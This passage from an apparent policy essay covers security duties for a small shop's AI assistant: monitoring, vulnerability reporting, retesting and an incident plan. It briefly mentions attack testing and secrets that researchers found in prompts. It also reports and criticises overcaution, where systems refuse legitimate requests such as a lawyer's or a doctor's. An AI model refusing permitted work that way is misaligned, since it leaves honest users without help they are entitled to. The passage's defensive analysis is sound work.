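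Someone has to review the logs once the product is live. *AI Insights* calls for monitoring all communication "without exception", but a small shop can't read every conversation and its customers wouldn't want it to. Software can flag refused refunds, blocked replies and unusual computing costs, and an employee can check those cases each week. The Code requires operators to tell users how the company will use and store their data and whether employees may review it. Deleting old logs on a fixed schedule limits what a leak could expose.

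Outsiders often find a weakness first, as Yang and colleagues did. The Code requires companies to publish a policy on how to report vulnerabilities. The shop would need only one web page, with an email address that someone reads, a promise to reply within a few days, and an assurance that the shop won't sue people who test in good faith.

The shop should repeat both sets of tests whenever the model changes or the shop edits the prompt or adds a tool. McCauley and colleagues' comparison suggests that a different model may follow the same prompt much less reliably. The Code recommends that companies supplying AI systems offer previews and numbered versions, so that customers can evaluate a change before adopting it. If the shop's provider does this, the shop can stay on the old version until the new one passes, though this only delays the change if the provider later withdraws the old version.

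The shop should repeat the tests at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, as well as after each change, because new attacks can appear while the product stays the same. Each round should add any methods made public since the last one and keep all the attacks that once worked, because a later update can undo an earlier repair.

Finally, the shop needs a plan for incidents, short enough to follow in a hurry:

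1. Switch off the affected tool, or the whole assistant, and name in advance the people allowed to do so.
2. Cancel any exposed passwords or keys.
3. Save the relevant logs before the schedule deletes them.
4. Check what the user obtained and whether it affects anyone else.
5. Restore the last version that passed the tests, or repair the current one and test it.
6. Tell the people affected and, where the law requires it, the regulator.
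7. Add the successful attack to the test set.

The Code requires companies to test the plan as well as write it. The shop could spend an hour pretending that its assistant has issued 200 false refunds, to find out whether anyone knows how to turn off the refund tool. The shop can leave legal action against the user until these steps are complete, and the saved logs will help if it decides to take it.

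### Objections to a moving standard

Critics can fairly call "best practice" vague. Its meaning depends on what other companies are doing, so developers can't easily follow it and may learn what it required only when a court finds that they fell short. The terms "appropriate" and "state of the art" in the AI Act raise the same difficulty. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for interpreting such terms and criteria for adjusting safeguards to the risk, but courts don't have to follow these academic proposals.

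A rule has to be somewhat vague to last, because a law that required a particular filter would still require it after attackers had learned to defeat it. Several of the Code's requirements are also fairly concrete, since anyone can check whether a company has an inventory, a reporting policy and a tested incident plan. The vaguest requirement is that companies ensure their systems can withstand attacks. If David C is right, nobody could meet that requirement literally, and the Code itself accepts that more risk will remain in AI systems even after companies apply controls. The requirement makes more sense as a duty to take suitable steps than as a guarantee of success.

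The cost of keeping up may also favour large companies. A small developer can't pay people to attack its defences for thousands of hours, as Anthropic can. Haber sees a similar division among professionals who use AI, where independent practitioners can't afford the thorough checks that well-resourced organisations can. If courts treated the largest companies' methods as the minimum, small developers might have to give up their products or buy everything from a few big suppliers.

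The UK government lets operators consider the cost of a control, and the European Union lets providers of high-risk systems scale their quality procedures to the size of the company. But the EU rule still requires the necessary level of protection, which is reasonable because a data leak harms customers just as much when the company is small. The fairest way to reduce the burden on developers is to give the product less power. An assistant that can only search a catalogue needs far less testing than one that can issue refunds, and moving a key out of the prompt takes little work.

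The routine could also become a checklist. A company could rerun the same 100 attacks every quarter, pass each time and learn nothing about new ones. It could keep logs that nobody reads and still satisfy the Code's requirement on logging. An ETSI document on assessing compliance with the standard may help buyers compare suppliers, but it could also lead companies to collect evidence for an assessor instead of looking for faults.

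No routine entirely prevents this, but a developer can make it less likely. Each round of tests should include new attacks, preferably from someone who didn't build the product. The developer should record what the tests found and what changed in response. If a year of testing has led to no changes, the tests are probably too easy. The home address and mapping key that Yang and colleagues found in prompts suggest that even a dull checklist has some value for a developer who would otherwise do nothing.

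The most serious objection is that the duty could make products worse for honest users. A developer who fears blame for harmful answers but not for useless ones has a reason to make its product refuse too much. Haber gives the examples of a lawyer who can't get new scholarship because of a strict filter and a doctor who can't review preliminary research. The Code's second principle mentions functionality and performance alongside security, but none of its provisions requires a company to measure how many legitimate requests its defences block.

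Developers can correct for this by treating a needless refusal as a failed test. Otherwise they may choose a slightly more robust model that refuses far more harmless requests, a trade-off that Guo and colleagues measured. The shop uses its set of ordinary questions to check for needless refusals, and it should reject an update that blocks many more of these questions, even if the update also stops more attacks. Limits in ordinary software avoid much of the problem, because a cap on refunds doesn't stop the assistant from answering a question about tents.
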